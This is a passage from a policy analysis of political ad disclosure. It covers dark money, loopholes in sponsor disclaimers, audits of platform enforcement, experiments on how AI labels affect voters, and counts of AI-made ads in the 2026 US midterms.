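The method is older than super PACs. In 1970, milk producers planned to give $2 million to President Nixon's re-election effort. On legal advice, they arranged to split the money into gifts of up to $2,500 to hundreds of committees in different states, so that the reports wouldn't reveal its source.

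Today, donors can obscure who paid for an ad by passing money through only two or three groups. Last Best Place PAC spent $29.3 million on television ads in Montana's 2024 Senate race. Its main donor was Majority Forward, a nonprofit affiliated with the Senate's Democratic leaders, so even a disclaimer listing top donors would mainly have given viewers another unfamiliar name. Majority Forward also gave more than $81.7 million to Senate Majority PAC, which provided initial funding for a new super PAC, WinSenate, to buy ads. On the Republican side, One Nation gave more than $63 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that began advertising the day before One Nation stopped.

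Incomplete donor disclosure is now normal. Outside groups spent $2.2 billion on broadcast television in the 2024 federal races. The Wesleyan Media Project attributes only 20% of that to groups that fully disclosed their donors, 68% to groups that disclosed their donors but also took dark money, and 12% to groups that disclosed none.

A chain can also hide which side a sponsor is on. Massoglia describes a nonprofit, Building America's Future, that gave more than $35 million to super PACs whose ads seemed to support Harris while falsely suggesting that her campaign backed divisive policies.

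Voters can sometimes find out who funded an ad but not why. AI and cryptocurrency companies had put more than $321 million into super PACs by mid-2026, and Petry notes that in one New York primary the AI-funded groups ran ads about immigration and health care, not technology.

Most of this spending is legal, so the FEC can do little about it. The FEC has also been mostly unable to act on violations because it lacks a quorum.

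### Committees that form too late to report

Super PACs report their donors on a fixed schedule. If a super PAC receives its money after the last reporting period before an election, voters learn who the donors are only after they have voted.

In the weeks before Kentucky's May 2026 primary, a new group called Kentucky 4th PAC spent $6.5 million supporting Representative Thomas Massie, who lost. The pro-Israel group AIPAC passed more than $5 million to two other groups shortly before the congressional primaries in Illinois. Another super PAC, with ties to Republican operatives, spent at least $3.1 million in Democratic primaries in Nebraska, Pennsylvania and Texas, apparently to help candidates it thought would be easier to beat. None of these groups had to file its fundraising report until after the vote.

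The ads could carry a correct "paid for by" notice throughout, and it worked as the law intended, but a reporter who looked up the name on it would have found no donors.

### Online ads

The 60-day test covers television and radio but not the internet. A group can name a candidate in an online ad the day before an election and report nothing, as long as the ad doesn't expressly tell people how to vote. About 320 groups that hide their donors spent more than $281 million on online ads in the 2024 cycle without reporting any spending to the FEC.

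The public knows this only because some platforms chose to publish their ad sales. The Brennan Center's *Online Ad Spending in 2024 Election Totaled at Least $1.9 Billion* (2025) puts all political advertising on the four largest platforms that publish usable data at $1.9 billion, so hidden sources paid for about a sixth of it. The FEC's 2023 internet rules covered how notices should look and did not close this gap.

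The FEC's exemptions for bumper stickers and other small items matter much less, because such items have little room for deception.

### Paid influencers

The FEC's campaign spending rules don't cover payments to social media influencers, and the Federal Trade Commission's disclosure rules for influencers apply to commercial products but not to politics. More than a quarter of digital content creators said someone had approached them about promoting political content during the 2024 election, according to Petry. Platform ad archives generally omit these payments, so nobody has a reliable total.

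California requires a disclaimer on paid political posts. During the 2026 race for governor, Tom Steyer's campaign paid one popular influencer $100,000, and several candidates sought similar help. Critics accused influencers of leaving out the disclaimer. The accusations don't establish how many did, but they show how hard the rule is to enforce when a paid post looks the same as an unpaid one.

Campaigns and outside groups have also bought accounts with thousands of followers, deleted the old posts and renamed the accounts. Buyers get an immediate audience, and viewers have almost no way to trace the accounts to them.

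### Whether anonymous groups attack more

Chand (2017), in *"Dark Money" and "Dirty Politics"*, examined more than 13,000 expenditures by outside groups in the congressional elections from 2010 to 2014. Groups that concealed their donors were more likely to run negative ads. Liberal and conservative groups were about equally negative overall, but conservative groups used anonymous attacks the most. Chand suggests this may reflect their support from businesses that prefer to avoid publicity.

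We would expect this if having to give a name restrains sponsors and attacks work better when they come from groups voters don't know. But donors who want to pay for attacks may choose groups that will hide their names. In that case, a law forcing groups to name donors might move the attacks elsewhere without reducing them.

### Audits of Facebook's political ad archive

Facebook's disclaimer policy relies on advertisers to declare that their ads are political. Facebook also reviews undeclared ads, mostly with software. If it finds a political ad that is already running undeclared, it takes the ad down and stores it in the public archive with a note that it ran without a disclaimer, but the archive never shows who paid for the ad.

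For *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022), Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues collected 33.8 million ads from July 2020 to February 2021. The ads came from 215,030 pages that had each run at least one ad Facebook treated as political. Facebook flagged 72,678 undeclared ads as political within two weeks of their first appearance. In a random sample of 300 flagged ads from American advertisers, the researchers found that 55% were not political under Facebook's own definition, and about a quarter of the sample advertised ordinary products and services. Facebook's system may have flagged one shop's ad because the shop was called Mayors.

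If the same error rate held worldwide, about 32,500 of the flags were correct. Over the same period, Facebook missed 116,963 undeclared ads from pages that were clearly political. It would therefore have caught about 22% of the undeclared political ads and been wrong more often than right about the ads it flagged or should have flagged.

Even 22% is probably too generous, because the calculation counts a flag as correct when the researchers couldn't agree whether the ad was political, which happened with 23% of the sample. The study also left out pages that had never declared a political ad and never been caught running one.

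Facebook often flagged ads too late to matter. More than 55,000 ads had already ended or run for over a week when they were flagged. The worst offenders kept buying ads, even during Facebook's temporary ban on political ads in the United States after the 2020 election. Among clearly political pages, Facebook missed 0.85% of ads in the United States and up to 45% in some other countries.

The archive was still fairly complete for the pages in the study because most advertisers declared their ads. By these figures, undeclared ads made up only about 3.5% of the political ads the researchers identified. But the system worked badly when advertisers didn't volunteer the information.

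Smaller audits of the 2018 elections had found both kinds of error. In *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), Matias and colleagues tried to place 238 harmless ads on Facebook, some of them about Veterans Day events and national parks. Facebook wrongly blocked 10. Google blocked none of its test ads, either because it was more accurate or because it was hardly enforcing its policy. In Brazil, *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020), by Silva and colleagues, found political ads missing from the archive because advertisers hadn't declared them to Facebook. A few of those ads were missing even though they carried the disclaimer that Brazilian election law required.

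Later results from Europe are no better. Bouchaud and Liénard (2024), in *Beyond the Guidelines*, used data on all ads that targeted 16 EU countries and estimated that Meta, Facebook's parent company, acted on only 7.7% of undeclared political ads. More than 60% of the ads it did treat as political fell outside its own guidelines. Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin, in *No Embargo In Sight*, estimated that Meta caught under 5% of undeclared political ads and found pro-Russian propaganda among the ads that got through.

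### Meta and Google leave the EU market

The EU's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires platforms to label political ads, archive them and publish information about spending and targeting. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU instead. Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024 and completed it on 22 September 2025. Meta announced its withdrawal on 25 July 2025 and stopped on 6 October.

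Google objected in *An update on political advertising in the European Union* that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably at scale and that there was no reliable data on local elections in all 27 countries. Meta complained in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) of legal uncertainty and limits on targeting. The audits partly support Google's point about definitions, since even trained researchers often disagreed about what was political, but a company also has to identify political ads in order to ban them.

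One immediate effect was that Google deleted seven years of European political ad history, according to AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025). The EU planned a public repository for April 2026 at the earliest. In the meantime, the Netherlands relied on sponsors' own reports. AlgoSoc's researcher tracked 65 campaigns in the autumn 2025 election, and only 43 had reported even which media they used.

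Political ads also kept running after Meta's ban. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* reported early on that Meta had classified only 19 of 181 ads as political and removed them. Many of the others avoided party branding and promoted surveys, local events or government initiatives, much as American issue ads had avoided the magic words.

During the campaign for Hungary's election of 12 April 2026, one pro-government group launched 183 political ads after Meta's ban, spending at least €200,000, according to Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026). Meta later classified 84% of them as political, but many had already reached large audiences. Hungary had no working authority to enforce the EU regulation against sponsors at the time.

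In *The Enforcement Gap*, Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues (2026) followed four anonymous Facebook pages that ran 662 ads for AI-made videos in one constituency of about 76,000 voters. One page, Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures"), ran 121 ads for five videos over 50 days. Its videos praised a small opposition party, which denied any connection, and criticised the main opposition candidate, who went on to win. When an ad ended, the page replaced it with an identical one within a day in 111 of 116 cases. Meta acted against individual ads but did not stop the page from relaunching them.

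In Cyprus, which voted on 24 May 2026, researchers found 2,457 political ads that had passed Meta's checks (Carolan, *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*, 2026). Meta removed fewer than 1% of them while they were running, and one candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. After the researchers met Meta's staff, 687 takedown notices appeared within 30 hours, which suggests Meta could have acted much sooner. MedDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* (2026) traced more than 450 ads to five anonymous operations.

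In Cyprus, the researchers found only one advertiser breaking Google's ban, with 15 ads, and they credited Google's verification of each account holder's identity. In Hungary, monitors reported 15 ads to Google, which removed none. Verifying advertisers' identities seems to keep out more prohibited ads than checking each ad's content, but it doesn't guarantee a response to complaints about the ads that get through.

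These counts show that the political ads that still run carry less information about their sponsors than properly declared ads did before the bans. They don't measure how many political ads the bans kept out, so they can't establish whether voters now see fewer.

### What these cases predict for AI disclaimers

Each route round the sponsor rules has a likely equivalent under AI disclosure laws.

| Route round the sponsor rules | AI equivalent | Weakness in the AI rule |
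|---|---|---|
| Issue ads without the magic words | An edit that falls just short of the legal definition | Thresholds such as "in whole or substantially" |
| Ads that end before the reporting window opens | A deepfake released before the law's time limit begins | Laws that apply only for 90 or 30 days |
| Secretive nonprofits and late-forming committees | An outside group makes the deepfake and the candidate stays out of it | Penalties that arrive after the vote |
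| Chains of payments | A vendor uses AI without telling the client | Duties that depend on what the sponsor knew |
| Paid influencers and bought accounts | A supporter posts the deepfake and the campaign shares it | Duties that cover only paid ads |

The prediction about definitions deserves the most confidence, because sponsors abandoned the magic words almost completely once those words triggered a legal duty. Misleading edits should cluster just below each state's legal threshold. For example, under Michigan's general rule, a sponsor could use AI to change only a candidate's expression in genuine footage and argue that AI had not "substantially" made the ad. A labelling rate that counts only ads the law covers would then be higher than the rate for all ads containing AI-made material.

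Outside groups are likely to produce a disproportionate share of the most deceptive deepfakes. Voters are less likely to blame a candidate for a group's ad than for the candidate's own, and a committee that forms a few weeks before an election may have spent all its money by the time a regulator fines it. In the 2026 Kentucky primary, the two biggest-spending groups, one of them Kentucky 4th PAC, both used AI imagery to show the opposing candidate in scenes that never happened. Candidates make such ads too. Broadcasters can refuse outside groups' ads, so the most deceptive ones are likely to move online.

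Labels will probably be rarer on free posts than in paid ads. Michigan's general rule doesn't apply to a supporter's unpaid post. Its deepfake rule may, but a campaign that shares a supporter's video can say it believed the video was real. AlgoSoc describes a far-right Dutch Facebook page that posted racist AI-made images and drew more engagement than any other political page in the country. Journalists found that two members of parliament ran it.

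The prediction about vendors has the weakest support, because sponsors usually know where their money came from, while a campaign may not know how a contractor made a crowd scene. If the prediction is right, disputes over missing labels will often be about who knew that AI was used, and campaigns will ask vendors to certify whether they used it. A careless campaign could also avoid asking so that it can deny knowing.

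Sponsors will probably exploit the time limits less than they did with issue ads. A fabricated clip does the most damage when the target has no time to answer it, so releasing it 91 days before an election to avoid a label would make it much less effective.

Taking down individual ads probably won't do much to stop a determined sponsor, whatever route it uses. Kutyakalandok's operators only had to upload the same file again. Voltsichina and colleagues point out that Facebook's archive doesn't record whether viewers saw an AI label, so outsiders would also struggle to measure the labelling rate there.

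Most evasion of the AI rules will probably be simpler than hiding a donor, which takes a nonprofit or a new committee and careful timing. A sponsor can hide the use of AI just by leaving out a line of text. Advertisers on Facebook mostly declared their political ads, but a "paid for by" line naming them probably did them little harm, whereas some campaign consultants told Greenwood (2026), in *Q&A*, that AI disclaimers hurt their credibility. The Facebook audits also suggest that a platform would catch few of the sponsors who left the label off.

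## Experiments on AI labels in political messages

Experiments give some support to campaign consultants who say that AI disclaimers hurt their credibility. Since 2022, researchers have put AI labels and warnings on campaign ads, policy arguments, news images and fabricated confessions. People usually thought less of a candidate whose ad carried a label. The labels did much less to weaken the message, and people told that a confession was fake still tended to think the person in it was guilty.

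### Fictional candidates and real state notices

The closest test of the state laws came in 2024 from New York University's Center on Technology Policy. Scott Babwah Brennen, Shelby Lake, Allison Lazard and Amanda Reid showed about 1,000 people two ads each for invented candidates in invented county commission races. Each ad carried the notice from Michigan's deepfake rule, Florida's notice or no notice, and seemed to come from a Republican, a Democrat or a candidate with no clear party. Participants rated how appealing and trustworthy the candidates were and how accurate the ad was, Brennen told Marketplace, and reported whether they would share, like or flag the ad on social media.

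People found candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads carried an AI notice, and were more likely to say they would flag those ads, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. The notices hurt candidates whether the use of AI was harmless or deceptive, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, which relays a Washington Post report.

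Brennen called the effects "honestly pretty small", partly because many viewers missed the notice. As many as 37% of participants did not recall any language about AI. If 63% of viewers saw the notice and it affected only them, its effect on them was about 1.6 times the average effect.

The 37% figure is rough. Michigan's notice refers to manipulation "by technical means" and doesn't mention AI, so someone who read it carefully could truthfully report seeing nothing about AI. Other participants may have guessed that they saw a notice. Still, far more people noticed than the one in ten that the eye-tracking studies suggest for a small notice in a feed. That is unsurprising, since these participants were watching the ads for a study and had no other posts to scroll to.

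The notices lowered ratings only for candidates of the viewer's own party and for candidates with no party. Brennen's team had expected the opposite. They attributed the result to people already rating the other party's candidates so low that a notice could hardly lower them further. Brennen thinks this makes the penalty more important than its size suggests, because ads rarely change which candidate people choose and do more to get supporters to donate and vote. But the candidates in the experiment were invented, and voters who have backed a real candidate for years probably have more reason to overlook a notice.

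Brennen was most surprised by the result for attack ads. Viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally when the ad had no AI notice. Adding one significantly lowered the attacker's ratings but didn't change the target's. Researchers had found a similar backlash with sponsor disclaimers, and it would help the target in a two-way race. Viewers seem to have blamed the attacker for using AI without revising what the ad had led them to think about the target.

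Participants also preferred requiring labels on every use of AI, however innocuous, a rule that most states have not adopted. They gave the least support to requiring labels only on deceptive uses. Yet people rate campaigns lower for disclosing a harmless use. The preference for broad rules is a good reason to think they will be popular, but it is not evidence that they help voters spot deception.

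### The consultants' experiment

The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), which represents people who make campaign ads, ran its own experiment. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes the mock ad it used, in which a mayoral candidate promotes himself and contrasts himself with his opponent. The foundation made two versions from the same script, one without AI and one in which AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different groups saw each version with or without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment to moment.

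As soon as the notice appeared, approval of the message "declined sharply" and viewers became more attentive and more sceptical. Trust fell measurably when the notice was in larger type, but many viewers missed it in smaller type. People less familiar with technology were more likely to report a loss of trust.

The notice increased mistrust even when the ad contained no AI. Testing it on such an ad is the most useful part of the design because it separates the effect of the notice from any effect of odd-looking AI footage. Sponsors would have no reason to label an ad made without AI, but the result suggests that a notice would cause a similar rise in mistrust if a campaign used AI only for something viewers can't see.

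The Campaigns & Elections account gives neither the sample size nor the size of the drop in ratings, so it is unclear whether "sharply" means more than the small effects Brennen reported. Moment-by-moment ratings also capture viewers at their most sceptical, and a dip when the notice appears could fade by the end of the ad.

The foundation's choice of notice may also have enlarged the penalty. It considered the wording the most generic in any state law, but "manipulated" is accusatory, unlike "generated." The experiments on wording below suggest that a notice containing "manipulated" probably hurts a sponsor more than one that mentions only AI.

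The study's sponsor, the AAPC Foundation, has an interest in the result. In the AAPC's 2026 survey of consultants, 59% used AI at least weekly in their work, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). The foundation calls the study "practitioner-led" in *Disclosed But Not Understood* (2026) and presents its findings partly as a warning to lawmakers about current disclaimer rules. The New York University team also found a penalty, which makes the direction of the result credible, but the two groups have ties. In its *October 17 2024 advocacy news* (2024), the AAPC named the university's center as a partner in an archive of political AI.

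### Disapproval and its consequences

Voters say that a notice does little to excuse AI. Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*, reports an AAPC Foundation poll of 1,568 likely voters in the 2026 midterms:

| Use of AI by a campaign | Unacceptable without a notice | Unacceptable with a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Video of an opponent saying something they never said | 95% | 93% |
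| A voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate | 84% | 80% |
| Fundraising emails and texts | 51% | 46% |

These figures give sponsors little reason to hope that a label will make a deepfake respectable. They also suggest that much of the objection is to using deepfakes at all, rather than to hiding their use.

Stated disapproval may not hurt a party, however. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three studies with more than 7,600 Americans and divides campaigns' uses of AI into operations, voter outreach and deception. People disliked deceptive uses, but a party's favourability did not drop significantly when it engaged in them.

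This appears to conflict with the New York University result. The most likely reason is that Americans have firm opinions of the parties but had no opinion of the invented county commissioners. A label probably hurts a first-time candidate for local office more than it hurts a party or a well-known senator.

### Labels on written arguments

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues tested whether AI labels change how persuasive a message is, rather than how people view a candidate. They did this with 1,601 Americans and four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each participant read an AI-written message about one policy and rated their support for it before and after on a 0 to 100 scale. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and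 some were told nothing about the author.

The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made almost no difference. People who saw it moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a margin of error of a little under two points either way. This rules out a large effect but not a modest one. At the low end of that margin, the label would have reduced the message's effect by 1.73 points, or about 18%.

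Inattention can't explain the result, because 94.6% of the people told that AI had written the message believed it. Among those told nothing, 31% thought AI was the author, so the label changed what roughly six people in ten believed about who wrote the message. But it hardly changed their opinions of the policy, their ratings of the message's accuracy, or their willingness to share it. Older participants may be an exception. An AI label made the message about three points less persuasive to them than a label naming a human expert, which matters in elections because older Americans vote at higher rates.

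Two features of the experiment probably helped the labelled messages. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, making them more reliable than many campaign ads. The label also described the author as an "expert" model trained in US policy, which is closer to a recommendation than any wording a state requires from sponsors.

Other experiments on text have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews several. In one, people found arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical ones credited to humans. In another, disclosure made little difference to the effect of messages tailored to the reader's personality. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a random sample of British adults, half of whom saw an AI label on an article. The label lowered their rating of the article's accuracy but had limited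 effects beyond that.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measured. People can rate a text lower because AI wrote it and still be persuaded by it. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier research in which ratings of a political message's quality did not necessarily match how much it changed people's minds. An experiment that measures only ratings can therefore make a label seem to protect people from persuasion more than it does.

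### "AI-generated", "manipulated" and "did not occur"

Wording matters more for images. Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. The posts had appeared online, and their subjects included politicians, celebrities and religious leaders. After an unrelated task to take their minds off the post, participants rated how much they believed its main claim.

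| Label | Change in belief, compared with no label (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| *October 2023* | |
| AI-generated | −0.14 |
| Manipulated | −0.27 |
| False | −0.23 |
| *December 2023* | |
| AI-generated, and could mislead people | −0.34 |
| Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead people | −0.28 |

These effects are modest. A drop of 0.14 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile, and a drop of 0.34 to about the 37th. "Manipulated" had a clearly larger effect than "AI-generated", while the gap between "False" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. The plain "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. In October, every label that did not mention AI reduced sharing.

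People seem to read some labels as accusations. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), earlier tests found that people correctly connected "AI Generated" with AI content, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. That implication is appropriate for a fabricated speech but unfair for an AI-made crowd scene. Every image in the Wittenberg experiments was misleading, so the results can't show how much the harsher label would harm an honest sponsor.

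Michigan's deepfake notice uses the word "manipulated" and states that the speech or conduct "did not occur". The New York University team compared it with Florida's notice and found significant differences in how people reacted. Brennen thought "manipulated" communicates a lot, but people who saw Michigan's notice mostly assumed that the ad's makers used something like video editing. They thought of AI only when the notice named it. This confusion is harmless for a voter deciding whether a candidate really made a speech, but it would matter to someone who wants the label to inform the public about how campaigns use AI.

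The comparison can't separate the effects of the two parts of Michigan's wording, because one notice had both and the other had neither. The Wittenberg results therefore indirectly support the advice to tell viewers that the event never happened. No experiment has yet tested that phrase alone against "AI-generated".

Adding detail to a label seems to help less than choosing the right words. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 people saw AI images with basic, moderate or very detailed labels. They found the detailed labels more transparent but didn't engage with the images differently. Explaining why someone used AI may have more effect. *Unspectacular Feed* describes work by Li and Lu in which people reacted better to AI-made news images when the label gave the reason as protecting someone's privacy rather than saving money. Even then,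 people trusted the news organisation less than one that used photographs.

### When viewers know that the video is fake

A label could succeed at every step and still leave a false impression. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this with videos they made themselves, so participants could not have seen them before. In their second experiment, 275 Americans watched a 60-second clip of a fictional local official, John Carter, apparently filmed in secret in a bar admitting he took a bribe. Some saw an actor perform the scene, and others saw a deepfake with a different actor's face. A control group saw the actor's version with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words.

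Before watching the clip, people read no warning, a general warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". They then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning it was impossible to say.

| Warning | Guilt rating after the deepfake | Guilt rating after the real video |
|---|---|---|
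| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group's average guilt rating was −0.29. The deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning, so the warning removed about 63% of the video's influence. In the first experiment, with 175 people, warned viewers also rated Carter guiltier than the control group did. Clark and Lewandowsky report that the video influenced even people who said they believed the warning.

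The groups in the second experiment had only 34 to 48 people each, so the 63% could easily be far off. Participants were also judging the guilt of a fictional man in a fictional deepfake, and some may have taken the confession as part of the story they were meant to accept. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. A third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, featured a vegan influencer who seemed to confess to eating meat. It produced a similar pattern, but it had no control group to show what people would have thought without the confession.

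A later set of experiments, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used a video of a supposed witness. Among about 1,000 people, a warning accounted for 18% of the variation in how fake the video seemed but only 6% in how reliable people found its information. The warning did more to convince viewers that the video was fake than to stop them relying on it. Emotion may be part of the reason. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave negative feelings even when the viewer knows the scene is synthetic.

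These warnings were also tested under better conditions than any campaign notice will have. They came before the video, and the researchers dropped participants who failed a question about what they had watched. Suppose a notice in an ad works as well as Clark and Lewandowsky's warning on viewers who take it in, and has no effect on the rest. If 63% of viewers take it in, the share who recalled a notice in the New York University experiment, it would remove about 40% of the deepfake's influence overall. If 10% do, it would remove about 6%.

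Warnings can also undermine true videos. Telling people that the *real* bar confession was a deepfake lowered the guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29, but the equivalent drop in the third experiment was smaller and could have been chance. A guilty politician could exploit this effect by falsely calling a real video fake. Persily, quoted by Axios, considers that a bigger danger than people being fooled by AI-made media.

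General warnings have a similar drawback. The one in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment made people less sure of Carter's guilt without making them any more likely to think the video was fake, whichever version they saw. In an earlier study, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people watched four authentic videos and one deepfake after a warning that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% picked only the deepfake, and nearly half chose more than one video. These results favour labels on particular ads over public campaigns warning voters about deepfakes.

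### How much trust unlabelled images gain

The theory of implied authenticity predicts that labeling some content will make people trust the rest. *Implied Authenticity Effect* provides the best direct measure, from an experiment with 877 people in Germany. Participants saw twelve Instagram-style posts, six with AI-made or AI-altered images, and judged whether the events had happened. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-generated" labels, and a third saw "Misleading" labels.

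Both labels made AI images less believable, by 0.27 standard deviations on average. People who had seen labels also found unlabelled images slightly more authentic, by roughly 0.05 standard deviations.

Those two numbers give a rough estimate of when partial labelling does harm. If a share *c* of deepfakes carry a label, the average change in belief across all deepfakes is −0.27*c* + 0.054(1 − *c*). When *c* is above one sixth, this is negative, so people believe deepfakes less overall. On these figures, a rule that gets a quarter of deepfakes labelled does more good than harm, but one that almost every deepfake maker ignores could do slight harm. This calculation assumes that viewers gain the same trust in unlabelled images however many labels they see, which is unlikely when *c* is very low, because voters would seldom see a label.

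*It Works When It Works* offers a reason why the effect is so small. Its second experiment looked at how people judged unlabelled AI-made political images after seeing labelled ones, and found a total effect near zero because two reactions cancelled each other out. The missing label made the later images seem more authentic, but having seen labelled fakes made people more suspicious in general. The balance could shift if voters came to believe that all AI-made images were labelled.

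Explaining the labelling rule to voters may not stop them from mistakenly finding unlabelled messages more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research on warnings about disputed news, in which unlabelled items still gained credibility after participants had learned how the labelling worked.

Labels also lead people to confuse how an image was made with whether the claim beside it is true, which may be the more serious error in politics. In the two experiments in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 people, labels on AI images made people believe and share political news posts less, even when the claims were true. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study that also found the opposite mistake, in which participants who saw labels became more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made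 images. A campaign that pairs a false claim with real footage could therefore benefit from the labels on its opponents' ads.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ most clearly in what people had to judge. Gallegos and colleagues asked about a policy and found that the label did not make the message less persuasive, while Brennen's team asked about the candidate who ran the ad and found that the label lowered opinions of that candidate. Brennen's attack ads show the same split within one experiment, since the label changed opinions of the attacker but not of the target. A label gives viewers information about the sponsor's conduct, so they revise their opinion of the sponsor.

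The medium matters because text and video persuade differently. A written argument for paying college athletes is as strong as its reasons, whoever wrote it. A video of an official taking credit for a bribe persuades because it looks like a recording, so a label removes most of its value as evidence. That would explain why labels reduced belief in images in the Wittenberg experiments and guilt ratings in the Carter experiments, though they eliminated neither.

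Whether people notice a label explains some of the rest. Gallegos and colleagues stated who had written the message, and nearly all participants took it in. Ordinary video labels inform far fewer people. The research company MediaScience tested four kinds of label on AI-made product ads with 900 Americans. According to Marketing Dive, 49% of people who saw a text label throughout the ad realised that AI had made it, compared with 38% of those who saw an icon and 36% of those who saw no label. Even the best label therefore informed only about one in five of the people who would not otherwise have known. In TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*, the company's chief executive, Duane Varan, concluded that "if the creative is good, disclosure does not hurt it".

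That conclusion probably doesn't carry over to campaigns. Viewers of a product ad have no opposing candidate to sympathise with and less reason to suspect a fabricated scene. Few people learned anything from the labels, which would also have hidden most of any penalty.

The effect of an AI label may also depend on what people assume about the surrounding content. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, described in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, participants saw identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. They trusted the profiles credited to AI less, but only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. Voters in 2026 see such a mixture. If AI-made ads became the norm, a label might stop counting against a sponsor. The consultants' finding that people who know the technology better lose less trust also suggests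 this.

### Which earlier predictions hold

The sponsor experiments implied that a generally worded AI disclaimer would do little to weaken an ad's message, and that prediction has held up fairly well. Before Brennen ran the experiment, Brennen and Perault (2024) had concluded in *The new political ad machine*, from existing research on disclaimers, that AI disclaimers would not significantly curb the risks. The main evidence against the prediction is the drop in approval that the AAPC Foundation found, but its notice contained the word "manipulated", so the result is not a clean test of general wording.

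Weaker but consistent evidence supports the prediction that more specific notices work better. It comes from comparisons of the labels "manipulated" and "AI-generated" and from the large effect of telling viewers that a particular video was a deepfake. The earlier sections gave no reason to expect that the video would still influence viewers so much after that warning. A viewer may read, understand and believe a notice and still fail to disregard what she saw.

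Research on sponsor notices also suggested that a legally required notice might make an ad more credible, as "I approve this message" sometimes does. Neither campaign-ad experiment found any sign of this. The AI notices lowered trust in the candidate or the message, so any credibility gained from the association with regulation was too small to offset the effect of mentioning AI.

The worry about honest sponsors has the strongest support, because harmless uses of AI drew a penalty in the New York University experiment and the consultants found that people mistrusted even an ad with no AI in it. The effect is small, but in Wu and colleagues' model even a small loss gives sponsors a reason to hide their use of AI when they are rarely caught or fined.

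Nobody has tested the prediction that outside groups will escape the penalty. Brennen's ads and the consultants' mock ad all came from candidates. An experiment that attributed the same labelled deepfake to either a candidate or an unfamiliar committee could help show whether disclosure rules push the worst ads towards groups that voters can't hold responsible.

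## AI disclaimers in the 2026 US campaign

The 2026 midterms were the first American elections in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made ads, so they give a first look at how sponsors behave under AI disclosure laws outside an experiment. Fewer than a third of the AI-made ads that researchers had found by the autumn carried an AI disclaimer. That figure doesn't measure how many sponsors broke the law or how the labels affected viewers.

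### How many ads researchers found

The best counts come from the Wesleyan Media Project. In the spring, its staff began listing ads known to contain AI-made or AI-altered material. They published the first count in May and updated it twice before the election.

| Count published | AI ads found | Spending on them | Ads with an AI disclaimer | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
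| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 70% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% | 80% |
| 15 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 27% | 81% |
| 12 November, reported by Nieman Lab | Not given | $187 million | Not given | 90% |

The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) gave the May figures in a release and noted that 20 of the 33 ads had first run since the beginning of April. The September figures are from its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). Greenwood (2026) gives the October figures in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* and adds that the ads had run in 34 states.

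These sums are large for a new technique but a small part of campaign spending. In May, AI ads accounted for about 1% of the nearly $2 billion spent on congressional and gubernatorial advertising. The October total, which covers the whole election cycle, is less than a third of what both parties' sides spent on Senate races alone in the two weeks to 11 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

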